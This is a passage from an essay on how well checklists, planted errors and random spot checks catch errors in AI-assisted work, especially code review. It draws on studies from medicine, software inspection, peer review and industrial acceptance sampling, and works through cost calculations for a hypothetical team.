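The checklist was only part of the programme. Hospitals also put the necessary supplies on one cart, reviewed each day whether patients still needed their catheters, and told staff how many infections had occurred. The study had no comparison group. England then tried to reproduce the result in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in its adult units fell 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days, but Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections that was already under way. Infections became rarer in both places, but neither study shows how much the checklist contributed.

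Two large randomised trials directly tested whether checklists reduce deaths. In one of them, BetterBirth (2017), Katherine Semrau and colleagues introduced the WHO's childbirth checklist, with coaching, at 60 health facilities in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and compared them with 60 similar facilities. After two months, birth attendants carried out 73% of the recommended practices at the coached facilities and 42% at the others. The combined rate of newborn deaths, maternal deaths and serious maternal complications was 15.1% with the programme and 15.3% without it.

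In Brazil, researchers randomly assigned 118 intensive-care units to use a daily checklist with goals and reminders or to carry on as before. Staff in the checklist units followed several recommended practices more often. In those units 32.9% of patients died, compared with 34.8% in the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors (CHECKLIST-ICU, 2016).

Both trials show that people can do more of what a list asks without saving more lives. The benefit depends on how many additional people carry out a step and on how much harm that step prevents:

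harm avoided per case = (rise in the share of cases where the step is done) × (harm the step prevents when done)

If a checklist leads staff to take a step in 30 more of every 100 cases, and the step prevents two deaths per 100 cases in which they take it, the checklist prevents 0.6 deaths per 100 cases. If the step prevents almost no deaths, or works only with equipment and skills that the hospital lacks, the same rise in adherence has almost no effect on deaths. Adherence in BetterBirth had also dropped to 62% after a year, as coaching tapered off, which would have reduced any benefit.

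Checklists look more effective in an emergency, when people have to carry out steps that they rarely practise. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps when they had a checklist for the crisis, compared with 23% when they worked from memory. The teams used these "read, then do" lists under pressure, and they knew what each instruction meant. Because the crises were simulated, the study could not measure deaths, and after BetterBirth it would be rash to assume that missing fewer steps would reduce deaths by the same proportion.

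### Lists for authors and approvers of AI output

Surgeons and pilots use these lists to prompt their own actions. The closest equivalent for AI output is a short list that an author goes through before submitting work, or an approver before releasing it. An author might confirm that she has opened every cited source, run the tests and removed any code she didn't ask for, and that she can explain what the change does. Opening every source would have exposed the two invented books in the Deloitte report, but not the real article that may not support the point it was cited for. An approver might confirm that someone has reviewed the final version, that the author has answered the comments and that the team knows how to undo the release.

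For the invented team, suppose that an author's list takes two minutes per change and lowers the share of changes with a serious error from 5% to 4%. With reviewers still reading 200 of the 480 changes and finding 60% of the errors in them:

| Per week | No list | List used properly | Half of authors only tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes with a serious error | 5% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Changes with a serious error | 24 | 19.2 | 21.6 |
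| Errors escaped | 18 | 14.4 | 16.2 |
| Author time on the list | none | 16 hours | up to 16 hours |

Used properly, the checklist prevents 3.6 escaped errors and takes 16 hours of the authors' time. Catching as many by reviewing more changes would take another 120 reviews, or 60 hours. The improvement from 5% to 4% is an assumption, and studies of surgery or aviation can't provide the right figure for code.

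False reassurance could cancel a checklist's benefit. De Jager and colleagues warn that ticking boxes can become a routine that gives staff a false sense of security. If half of the team's authors tick the boxes without checking, and reviewers relax because every box is ticked, escaped errors return to 18 a week once reviewers catch only 40% of errors instead of 60%. If all the authors used the list properly, the team would lose the whole benefit only if the reviewers' detection rate fell to 15%.

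The cockpit studies suggest some ways to reduce how often people tick items without checking them. The list should be short enough for someone who submits five changes a day, and each answer should require looking at the work. "Which test would fail if this change were wrong?" is harder to answer by habit than "Tests checked?". The author could paste the passage that supports each citation instead of confirming that she has read the source. She could still have an AI tool write convincing answers without looking at the work herself, so an approver should occasionally ask her to explain one.

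"Do, then confirm" suits routine submissions because authors already know the steps and can use the list to check for omissions. "Read, then do" is probably better for a rare and risky task, such as undoing a faulty release that is corrupting customers' data, for the same reason it helped surgical teams in a simulated crisis. A team could also learn from South Carolina and Norway that introducing a list means training people to use it.

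None of these studies tested whether a list helps a reader find hidden faults, which is the purpose of an inspection checklist. When a surgeon asks whether the patient has had antibiotics, someone in the room knows the answer. But a reviewer reminded to look for race conditions still has to work out how two processes could interfere, and the author may not know either.

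## Checklists for finding faults in code, manuscripts and AI output

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how programmers at IBM searched one another's work for errors using printed questions. One was "Is Each Branch Target Correct?", meaning whether the program goes to the right place after each decision. To answer it, a reviewer has to follow every branch, so an inspection checklist helps only a reviewer who can understand the work.

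### How a list directs a search

Reviewers know about many more faults than they think of while reading. A checklist can remind them of the rest, and it splits a vague task ("find what's wrong") into smaller searches they can do one at a time. It might also make reviewers more consistent. In 308 software inspections that industrial engineers carried out over three years, individuals differed by a factor of ten in how many faults they found per hour.

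The main worry is that reviewers will look for the listed faults and stop noticing others. If s is the share of serious errors that belong to a type on the list, then the overall detection rate is:

d = s × (detection rate for listed types) + (1 − s) × (detection rate for other types)

Suppose that reviewers find 60% of serious errors without a checklist, and that a checklist covering half of all serious errors raises the detection rate for those to 80%. The reviewers will find more serious errors overall as long as they still find more than 40% of the others. If the checklist covers only a quarter of serious errors, they must still find more than 53% of the others, so losing about 7 percentage points there through reduced attention cancels the gain.

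A little evidence suggests that reviewers do not narrow their search so easily. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes a controlled experiment in which seeing a comment about one bug did not lead reviewers to overlook other types of defect. But one comment is a much weaker prompt than 20 questions a reviewer has to answer.

A list can also impose an order of reading that doesn't suit the reviewer. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) reports observations of expert reviewers, recommended by others as especially good, working on real changes. They read opportunistically, choosing each step as their understanding of the change developed. They could still use a list at the end to check for anything they had missed, but a tool that made them answer the questions in sequence would probably get in their way.

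### Fagan's inspections

Fagan's checklists were part of a formal process. About four people had set roles, including a moderator, preferably from another project. Each person studied the work alone before the group met. At the meeting, one of them, usually the programmer who would write or had written the code, explained every piece of logic aloud while the group looked for errors. They recorded errors without discussing fixes, and the moderator later confirmed that every error had been fixed.

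Reviewers used the checklist during individual preparation, when they studied a ranking of the error types that recent inspections had found most often and a list of clues to each type. Fagan thought people had to learn how to find errors, not just be told to find them. He suggested starting a list by inspecting a representative piece of work and sorting the errors by type, origin, cause and the clues that revealed them.

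The insurer Aetna tried these inspections on a program of 4,439 lines. The inspectors found 38 errors per 1,000 lines and testers found another eight per 1,000, while the acceptance test and six months of use revealed no more. The inspections therefore caught 82% of the known errors. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, while Aetna's estimating software had predicted 62.

This result is impressive, but it comes from one program and doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist. In another comparison, inspected code at IBM had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in a "walk-through", a less formal group review. Unlike the walk-throughs, the inspections had trained moderators, fixed roles, systematic follow-up and checklists, any of which could explain the lower error count.

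### Checklists against unguided reading

To isolate a checklist's effect, researchers have to give similar reviewers the same work with and without one. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of reading a requirements document, which describes what a program should do. Some reviewers read without guidance, some used a checklist, and others used scenario-based reading, in which each reviewer follows a procedure for finding a particular class of faults. In a later replication with professionals, *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta argued that unguided and checklist reading both leave reviewers to search unsystematically.

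*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that Porter's team found no significant difference in the number of defects detected by checklist and unguided readers. Lanubile and Visaggio also found none. In one experiment, undergraduates with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms, but another student experiment found no difference in efficiency. Scenario-based methods have done better than checklists in some experiments, but not in all.

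Results from working engineers are no more encouraging. A statistical analysis of the 308 industrial inspections found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. Individual inspectors found about 53% of the faults on average, close to the rates Kemerer and Paulk reported for developers reviewing their own code.

A later experiment tested whether stronger guidance would help 67 Java developers at an outsourcing company in India, most of whom had little experience of code review. One group reviewed three code changes however they liked, a second had an 18-item checklist, and a third used a tool that took them through the same items for each relevant part of the code. Across all three groups, developers found an average of 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in one larger change and 2.4% in the other.

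Detection was so low that the experiment had little chance of revealing a benefit. The ordinary checklist seemed to help with the hardest change. The step-by-step version seemed to help with the small one, but this result disappeared once the researchers allowed for factors such as stress and hours already worked that day. Developers using the step-by-step version took about half an hour longer to complete the experiment. The most likely reason for the poor results is that participants did not understand the code. On average, they correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about each larger change.

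### Being told to look

Reviewers also learn from a checklist that a certain kind of fault matters. Braz and colleagues separated the effect of knowing this from the effect of the list itself. They asked 150 developers to review a 160-line code change that contained two security faults. The code registered users for a web service. When a database operation failed, it wrote the user's unencrypted password to an error log. It also stored passwords using MD5, a method of scrambling data that attackers have long known how to break.

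The researchers randomly assigned developers to four groups. One group received no special instruction, and the other three were asked to look for security faults. Two of those three also received a checklist. One got a 22-item version of a widely used security list, and the other got a seven-item version with only the questions relevant to the change. Both checklists had an item for each of the two faults.

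| Group | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Asked to look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Asked, with 22-item list | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Asked, with seven-item list | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

A single instruction produced nearly all of the improvement. Of the developers who received it, with or without a checklist, 84 of 117 (72%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 8 of 33 (24%) of those who did not, so the probability tripled. Braz and colleagues describe the developers who received the instruction as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is a ratio of odds, which rose from 0.32 to 2.55.

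The experiment does not rule out a useful effect from the lists. For MD5, the group given the seven-item list did seven percentage points better than the group given the instruction alone, and a rough calculation gives a range from 13 points worse to 28 points better. An experiment would need about 350 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%.

The participants' explanations suggest that a checklist helps reviewers find faults they already know how to recognise. Eight developers said the list made them recheck the code that wrote the password to the log, and they could recognise the fault once they looked there. Most of those who missed the MD5 fault despite having a list blamed a lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and decided it was a good choice. An item asking whether the code uses a secure method doesn't help someone who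 doesn't know which methods are secure.

Asking reviewers to look for security faults takes almost no effort, so it is a sensible first step for a team worried about them. However, the researchers had removed other problems from the code change, so they could not tell whether the instruction made people miss ordinary bugs. The instruction could also lose its effect if it appeared on every pull request. Asking reviewers to focus on security, speed, design and readability all at once gives them little focus.

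### Reporting checklists at medical journals

Medical journals have tried a different kind of list, which sets out what a paper should report. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), for example, covers randomised trials and includes items such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Authors can use it while writing, and reviewers can use it to spot missing information. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?* (2012) examined 41 sets of reviewer instructions and found that 46% mentioned such guidelines.

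Trials at the journal *Medicina Clínica* tested whether checklists help reviewers. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, randomly assigned manuscripts to receive an additional statistical reviewer, a suggestion that the usual reviewers use a checklist, both or neither. The same team later ran a second trial of reviewer checklists.

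*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined the two trials, which covered 152 manuscripts. Final manuscripts scored 0.19 of a standard deviation higher on quality when reviewers used a checklist, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.61, so the checklists may have slightly harmed the manuscripts, done nothing or helped considerably. In the 2007 paper, adding a statistical reviewer did improve reporting. A statistician brings knowledge that a clinician can't get from a reminder, as in the MD5 case.

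An online tool called COBPeer, which guides reviewers through CONSORT items, had more success. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that early-career researchers trained with the tool detected inadequate reporting in papers on randomised trials more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The comparison changed the reviewers, their training and their task as well as the checklist, but it still suggests that a junior reviewer can do narrow, well-defined checks and leave a senior reviewer more time to assess the argument.

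A full reporting checklist is also a lot of work for an unpaid reviewer, so Speich, Schroter and colleagues (2020) designed a randomised trial of a shorter one, described in *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*.

These lists work well for checking whether AI-written text includes the required information, but much less well for checking whether that information is true. A language model can fluently describe how researchers assigned patients to treatments when no such procedure took place. A paper can also report its methods completely and still use the wrong ones, the kind of error most BMJ reviewers missed in the experiment by Schroter and colleagues.

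### What a slower review costs

Checklist studies usually measure how many faults people find in an item. For a team with more work than it can read, the time spent on each item matters just as much. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) noted that everyone agreed inspections were effective, but that their economics were uncertain.

The invented team has 100 review hours a week, and 5% of its 480 changes contain a serious error. If each review takes t hours, the team catches:

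errors caught = (100/t) × 0.05 × d

As long as some changes go unread, the result depends only on d/t, the detection rate divided by the time per review.

| Effect of the list | Minutes per review | Detection rate | Changes reviewed | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 30 | 60% | 200 | 6 | 18 |
| Better detection | 30 | 70% | 200 | 7 | 17 |
| Quicker review | 20 | 60% | 300 | 9 | 15 |
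| Better detection, slightly slower | 35 | 70% | 171 | 6 | 18 |
| Better detection, much slower | 40 | 70% | 150 | 5.25 | 18.75 |

Raising the detection rate from 60% to 70% catches one more error a week, but only if the checklist adds no review time. At 35 minutes per review the gain disappears, and at 40 minutes the team catches fewer errors than it would without the checklist. Cutting the review to 20 minutes while keeping the detection rate at 60% would catch three more errors a week, the largest gain in the table.

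Reviewers who saved the ten minutes by reading faster would probably miss more errors, because reviewing a 100-line change in 20 minutes means reading 300 lines an hour, well above the speed Kemerer and Paulk recommend. The saving would have to come from work that doesn't find errors, such as working out what the change is for or looking for the relevant test. An author could save the reviewer some of that time by supplying this information with the change.

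Before AI, with only 160 changes a week, the team could have spent up to 37.5 minutes on each and still read them all. A checklist that raised detection to 70% would then have caught 5.6 errors instead of 4.8, although using every review hour would have made the queue much longer. Advice based on how many more faults reviewers find per item is therefore more useful to a team that reads every item than to one that reads less than half.

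The slower checklist can also make sense if the team ships only what it has reviewed. If each review takes 40 minutes and catches 70% of errors, the team ships 150 changes a week instead of 200, but missed errors fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 changes shipped, which could be a good trade-off for a payment system.

### An example list for AI-written code

All the experiments above used work written by people, so they don't show which questions would expose faults in AI-written code. Other research suggests some. Studies cited by Rahman and colleagues found insecure patterns in AI-written code and failures on tasks that required knowledge of the wider project. Rahman and colleagues also point out that even when code passes its tests, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the author considered unusual cases or whether AI-written tests prove anything. Developers studied by Newman and colleagues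 complained of unrequested code and of authors who couldn't explain their own changes.

The list below restates these problems as seven questions. It is an untested example, and several of the problems come from reviewers' reports rather than error counts.

| Question | Evidence to record | Why ask |
|---|---|---|
| Which lines solve the problem in the request? | A link to the request and the line numbers | Code can pass its tests and solve the wrong problem |
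| What did the AI add that nobody requested? | Each addition, with a reason to keep it | Authors submit AI-written code that they did not mean to include |
| What else in the project relies on the changed code? | The files, and the result of running one of them | AI-written code can fail when a task requires wider context |
| Which unusual input is most likely to break it? | The input tried and the output | Authors may not have considered unusual cases |
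| Which test fails if you reverse the main condition? | The test's name and its error message | AI-written tests may pass whatever the code does |
| Where does private data go when an operation fails? | Its path through the code, including log messages | 32 of 33 uninstructed reviewers missed the password in the log |
| Who can explain the hardest part? | A name, and that person's explanation in two sentences | Authors cannot always explain AI-written changes |

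A reviewer cannot answer any of these questions with "yes". The last one is also about who will maintain the code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a change written by a person.

Spending two minutes on each question would add 14 minutes to a half-hour review. Reviewers would then get through fewer changes in the same time, so they would have to find 88% of the serious errors in those changes, instead of 60%, for the team to catch as many as before. Authors are better placed to collect the evidence, but doing so for all 480 changes would take them 112 hours a week. The team could ask for the full list only on changes where an error would do serious harm, and for the first two answers on everything else.

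An AI tool may have written the answers, so the reviewer could reproduce one herself before relying on the rest, for instance by reversing the condition and running the tests. A checklist for AI-written reports could require similar evidence, such as the source sentence that supports each claim.

### Adding and retiring items

Fagan expected teams to update their checklists as they learned from new errors. The simplest way is to add a question each time reviewers miss an error, but the list then grows until people stop reading it carefully, as happened with some of the cockpit checklists.

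Suppose the invented team releases code with the password fault from the experiment by Braz and colleagues. The team should first establish whether a reviewer could have seen the fault in the change. If a server setting had leaked the password, a question about the code would not have helped. In this case, the faulty line was visible in the change. It copied a whole database query, which included the password, into the error message.

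A good question for the new checklist item would be "What would each new log message contain if the operation failed?" Asking "Does the code log passwords?" would be too narrow, because the next leak might involve an address or a bank account, and "Is the logging secure?" is too vague to direct anyone's search. The team could then test the question by giving the old change to a few colleagues who haven't seen it. If they miss the fault even with the question in front of them, the question needs rewriting.

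Each checklist item also takes review time. Adding one minute per review cuts the team's weekly reviews from 200 to about 194, so the team catches about 0.19 fewer errors a week. A one-minute item must help reviewers find one more serious error about every five weeks to break even, unless it targets an unusually harmful fault.

Items should come off the list when software can check them. A program can find every call to MD5 by name in all 480 changes, including the 280 that nobody reads, and it doesn't rely on a reviewer knowing that MD5 is unsafe. Before removing the item, the team should plant a few examples and check that the software flags them. The password question is harder to automate completely, because a rule that searches log messages for the word "password" would miss a logged query that contains a password under another name. The team could leave the obvious cases to software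 and keep the broader question for reviewers.

A checklist item may also become obsolete because authors or their tools stop making the error. Fagan compared the mix of errors in recent work with the usual mix. In his example, faults in the connections between parts of a program made up 31% of errors in one group of modules, compared with the usual 18%, so reviewers would have reason to check connections more closely. A team that uses AI could repeat the comparison whenever it changes models, since a new model may make different mistakes.

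A question that has found nothing for months may still be useful, because reviewers may have stopped looking for the fault. Slipping a known example into the queue would help show whether they still notice it. Fagan also insisted that managers never use inspection results to judge individual programmers. He had seen no manager do this in three years of inspections, but a programmer who expected blame would have good reason not to report the errors that the checklist depends on.

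## Spot checks: what a sample of the output can show

Checklists help with the work that reviewers read, but the invented team reads only 200 of its 480 weekly changes. It can learn something about the other 280 by spot-checking some of them. The number of checks needed depends mainly on how rare the errors are and hardly at all on the volume of work, which makes spot checks attractive when AI keeps raising that volume.

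### How many checks it takes

Let p again be the share of changes with a serious error. A change drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n changes drawn independently are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one faulty change is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a share p of the outputs contain errors, n random checks have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one of them. At p = 5%, that chance is 64% for 20 checks and 95% for 59. But a reviewer can miss an error in an output they check. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors in the outputs they check, p × d replaces p in the formula. When d is 60%, each check has a 3% chance of exposing an error, and the team needs 99 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

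| Share of changes with a serious error | Checks for a 95% chance, finding every error | Checks for a 95% chance, finding 60% | Review hours at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 50 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 249 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 2,496 |

The same 59 checks are about as informative for 48,000 changes as for 480, although about 55 would be enough for the smaller batch. Rarer errors require larger samples. If one change in 1,000 is faulty, the team would have to spend all its review hours for 25 weeks to be reasonably sure of finding at least one error.

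If reviewers find no errors in a sample, the formula also gives the highest error rate that is still plausible. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p if it would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 5%, so the limit is roughly p = 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 100 clean checks, the error rate could be as high as 3%. If reviewers find only 60% of errors, the limit rises to 3/(100 × 0.6) = 5%.

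A clean sample doesn't remove errors from the changes that nobody checked. If the team checks 100 changes, finds no errors and ships the other 380 unread, those 380 could still contain 19 serious errors. What the team learns from the sample reduces the number of errors it ships only if the team acts on it.

When reviewers do find errors, dividing the number found by n × d gives an estimate of p. Six errors in 200 random checks in a week imply 6/(200 × 0.6) = 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%, so differences from one week to the next will mostly be due to chance. Combining four such weeks narrows the interval to about 3% to 7%.

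These calculations require a random sample. Reviewers who choose the changes that look suspicious will catch more errors, but their findings will exaggerate the error rate among the rest. Authors must also be unable to predict which changes will be sampled, or they can take extra care over those.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Manufacturers have long used samples to decide what to ship. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed their sampling tables in the early 1930s and published them in 1940, according to the American Society for Quality's profile *Harold F. Dodge*. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the US military tested samples of bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

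In the simplest plan, an inspector draws n items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most c of them are faulty. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of a batch of 1,000, a sample of 134 and a limit of three faulty items. This plan accepts a batch with 1% faulty items about 97% of the time and a batch with 5% faulty items about 8% of the time. The 3% chance of rejecting the good batch is called the producer's risk, and the 8% chance of accepting the bad one is called the consumer's risk.

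A two-stage plan gives nearly the same protection with fewer checks. The inspector first draws 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one is faulty and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are faulty, the inspector draws another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain no more than four faulty items in total. Very good and very bad batches usually need only the first sample.

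NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding whether to accept a batch, not for estimating its quality. A factory also has to decide what to do with rejected batches. It can send them back to the supplier, or inspect every item and replace the faulty ones. Under the second policy, good batches go through with few faults and bad ones mostly get a full inspection, so the average quality of outgoing batches can't fall below a set level. For batches of 2,000, with a sample of 50 and a limit of two faulty items in the sample, the worst long-run average is about 2.7% faulty, however bad the incoming batches are.

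The invented team could treat each week's 480 changes as a batch, check 59 and ship the rest if it finds no errors. If reviewers catch 60% of faulty changes, a batch in which 5% are faulty would pass only 17% of the time. In the other weeks, the team would have to read everything. It would need an average of 410 reviews a week, which would take 205 hours, but it has only 100 hours. If 1% of changes were faulty, it would need an average of 185 reviews, which it could manage. Sampling saves effort only if the incoming work is already good enough to pass most of the time, as an industrial standard from ASTM points out.

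The team would also have to decide what counts as a batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans* quotes a definition that requires the items to be produced under uniform conditions. A week's changes may come from several AI models working on everything from test data to payments, and the team would learn little about payments from a sample that is mostly test data. One model's work on one kind of task is a better batch, but the team then needs a separate sample for each such batch.

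### A plan for work that never stops arriving

Pull requests arrive one at a time, like products on a conveyor belt. In 1943 Dodge proposed a plan for inspecting items that arrive this way, which Hryniewicz (2011) describes in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are clean, and then checks only a random fraction f. At the first fault, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

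If faults occur independently and inspectors recognise all of them, the long-run share of items checked is:

share checked = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ)

The plan adjusts itself. When faults are common, runs of i clean items are rare and inspectors check nearly everything, but when faults are rare, the share falls towards f. With f = 10% and i = 50, inspectors would check 59% of changes at an error rate of 5% and about 15.5% at an error rate of 1%. Reviewers who miss errors change the result, because only the errors they find send them back to full checking, so p × d again replaces p in the formula:

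| With f = 10%, i = 50 and 480 changes a week | Share checked | Review hours | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% faulty, reviewers find every error | 59% | 142 | 9.8 |
| 5% faulty, reviewers find 60% | 34% | 81 | 19.1 |
| 1% faulty, reviewers find every error | 15.5% | 37 | 4.1 |
| 1% faulty, reviewers find 60% | 13% | 31 | 4.4 |

If reviewers caught every error, the plan would require more checking than the team could do at the present error rate. With its real reviewers, the team could manage the plan, but only because they miss errors that should have sent them back to full checking, and slightly more errors would escape than the current 18. Reviewers who missed even more errors would make the plan appear to require less work.

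The 81 hours is also an average, and the work comes in long bursts. Each spell of full checking covers about 120 changes on average. Those changes arrive in a quarter of a week and take 60 hours to review, but the team has only 25 hours in that time, so it would have to hold changes back. Once errors fall to 1%, the plan takes about a third of the team's hours, and the rest could go to the riskiest changes.

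Hryniewicz considers the plan's weakest point to be the switch to full checking after one fault, because frequent switching disrupts the work. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a gentler version, in which inspectors return to full checking only if they find a second fault soon after the first. That version tolerates isolated faults but reacts too slowly to a sudden decline in quality, so in Dodge and Torrey's next version inspectors also check the four items after a fault.

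The formula relies on the process being "in control", which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines as a constant probability of a fault, with each item independent of the others. AI output easily breaks both conditions, because one misunderstanding can cause faults in a run of changes, and a new version of the model can suddenly alter the error rate.

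Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the average share of faults without this assumption. According to Hryniewicz, the limit is then (1 − f)/(1 + i × f) if inspectors replace the faulty items they find. For the plan in the table, this is 15%, compared with about 2.2% for independent faults. The average would reach 15% only if faults arrived as if timed to evade the inspector, so the real risk should lie somewhere between the two figures.

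### Deming's case against sampling

The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought that factories should usually inspect either everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calls this the all-or-none rule and traces it to his book *Out of the Crisis*. If checking an item costs k₁, letting a faulty one through costs k₂, and a fraction p of items are faulty, then skipping the check costs p × k₂ per item on average. Checking every item is therefore cheaper when p is above k₁/k₂, and checking none is cheaper when p is below it. When the error rate is stable and known, sampling doesn't change this choice, because the sampled items give the factory no new information about the rest.

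The earlier break-even rule for review has the same form, but it also allows for errors that reviewers miss. For the invented team, a half-hour review is worthwhile if an escaped error would take more than about 17 hours to deal with. By Deming's reasoning, the team should review every change above that threshold and none below it. If it can't review them all, it should start with the changes whose errors would take longest to deal with. Reviewing a random 42% of all changes is therefore hard to defend as a way of removing errors.

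But the team needs a value for p to apply the rule, and somebody has to notice when p changes. This is the best reason to keep sampling work that the team would otherwise ship unread. Suppose it checks 10% of such changes, or 48 a week if it applied the policy to everything, and a new model raises the error rate from 1% to 20%. Each check then has a 12% chance of exposing an error, so the team would expect to find the first one after about eight checks. By then 83 changes would have arrived, which takes less than a day at 480 changes a week.

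A small change is much harder to detect. If the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the team would find an average of 0.58 errors a week instead of 0.29, and could take months to notice the change. The team can therefore use a 10% sample to detect a collapse in quality, but not a gradual decline.

A 2017 post on Michel Baudin's manufacturing blog recommends accepting shipments uninspected from trusted suppliers and inspecting everything from new or doubtful ones until they improve. A team could treat a new AI model as a new supplier and read all of its first changes. It should do the same when it gives a familiar model a new kind of task, since a model that is reliable on one task may not be reliable on another.

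### When people expect a check

Random checks can improve even the work that isn't selected, if people take more care because their work might be checked. Two field experiments offer good evidence that audits change what people do, though neither involved AI or software.

Benjamin Olken (2007) studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Normally, a village project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for a random group of villages to be told before construction that they would be audited. Engineers later dug into the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Spending that the engineers could not account for fell from roughly 28% to 19%. Officials in the audited villages also gave more jobs to relatives, which suggests that some misconduct moved to where auditors were less likely to object.

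The experiment tested an audit that was certain to happen, not one with a small random chance of happening. A rare check deters less unless the consequences of being caught are greater. Suppose an author saves 15 minutes by not testing a change, and reviewers check one change in ten. Being caught must then take up at least 150 minutes of her time to make testing worthwhile, and more if reviewers sometimes miss the fault.

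The second experiment tested ways to make auditors report pollution accurately. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true values were above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. Auditors were assigned to these plants, were paid from a common fund and knew that someone would repeat a random sample of their readings. In the second year they also earned more for accurate reports. They became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their emissions.

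The four changes took effect at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much effect the repeated readings had on their own. It does suggest that code review could benefit from re-reading a random sample of approved pull requests, especially where reviewers have a reason to approve quickly, such as a target for the number merged.

Both experiments worked because people had money or a reputation to lose. An AI model has neither, so a spot check of its output deters only the person who submits or approves the work. If an agent writes and merges a change with no person in either role, a spot check can still reveal the error rate, but it won't make anyone more careful. To reduce errors, the team would have to use the findings to change the agent's instructions, its tests or the tasks it receives.

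### Checking the reviewers

Re-reading approved work finds few errors, even when the first reviewers are poor. The hypothetical team reviews 200 changes a week, of which ten contain a serious error, and the reviewers miss four of these. A colleague who re-read 20 approvals a week and also caught 60% of errors would find only about one a month, far too few to compare one reviewer with another.

Planted errors solve this problem because the person who planted them knows how many there are. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it. Screeners also see threats more often this way, which may help because people tend to miss rare targets.

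A team could copy faults that escaped in the past into harmless-looking changes and add them to the queue. If reviewers find 12 of 20, their detection rate is about 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. If they find 60 of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%. Planting 20 faults a week would take up a tenth of the team's reviews, so the team would do better to build up the total over months and to judge its overall performance before that of individuals. Planting copies of past faults also doesn't measure how well reviewers find new kinds.

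Reviewers should know that faults are sometimes planted in the output, but not when, and someone must remove every planted fault before release. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to the open-source operating system Linux, without permission, to see whether reviewers would notice them. In April 2021 a leading Linux maintainer banned contributions from the university.

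Two independent reviews can also reveal how much both reviewers missed. Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 errors in a long AI-written report, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at 20. In general, if the reviewers find a and b errors, with m in common:

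estimated total = a × b / m

If two reviewers check the same output independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. In this example, one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark some, release them and see how many of the next catch carry marks.

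The estimate assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. But some errors are usually easier for everyone to find. A report might have 20 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer would find 20 errors, 16.4 of which the other would also find. The formula would then estimate a total of 24.4, so they would conclude that they had missed about one error between them, when they had really missed more than 16. The calculation is therefore more useful as a lower limit. If the two lists barely overlap, many errors must remain, but if they match closely, the reviewers may just have found the same easy ones. Two AI reviewers built on the same model are especially likely to miss the same errors.

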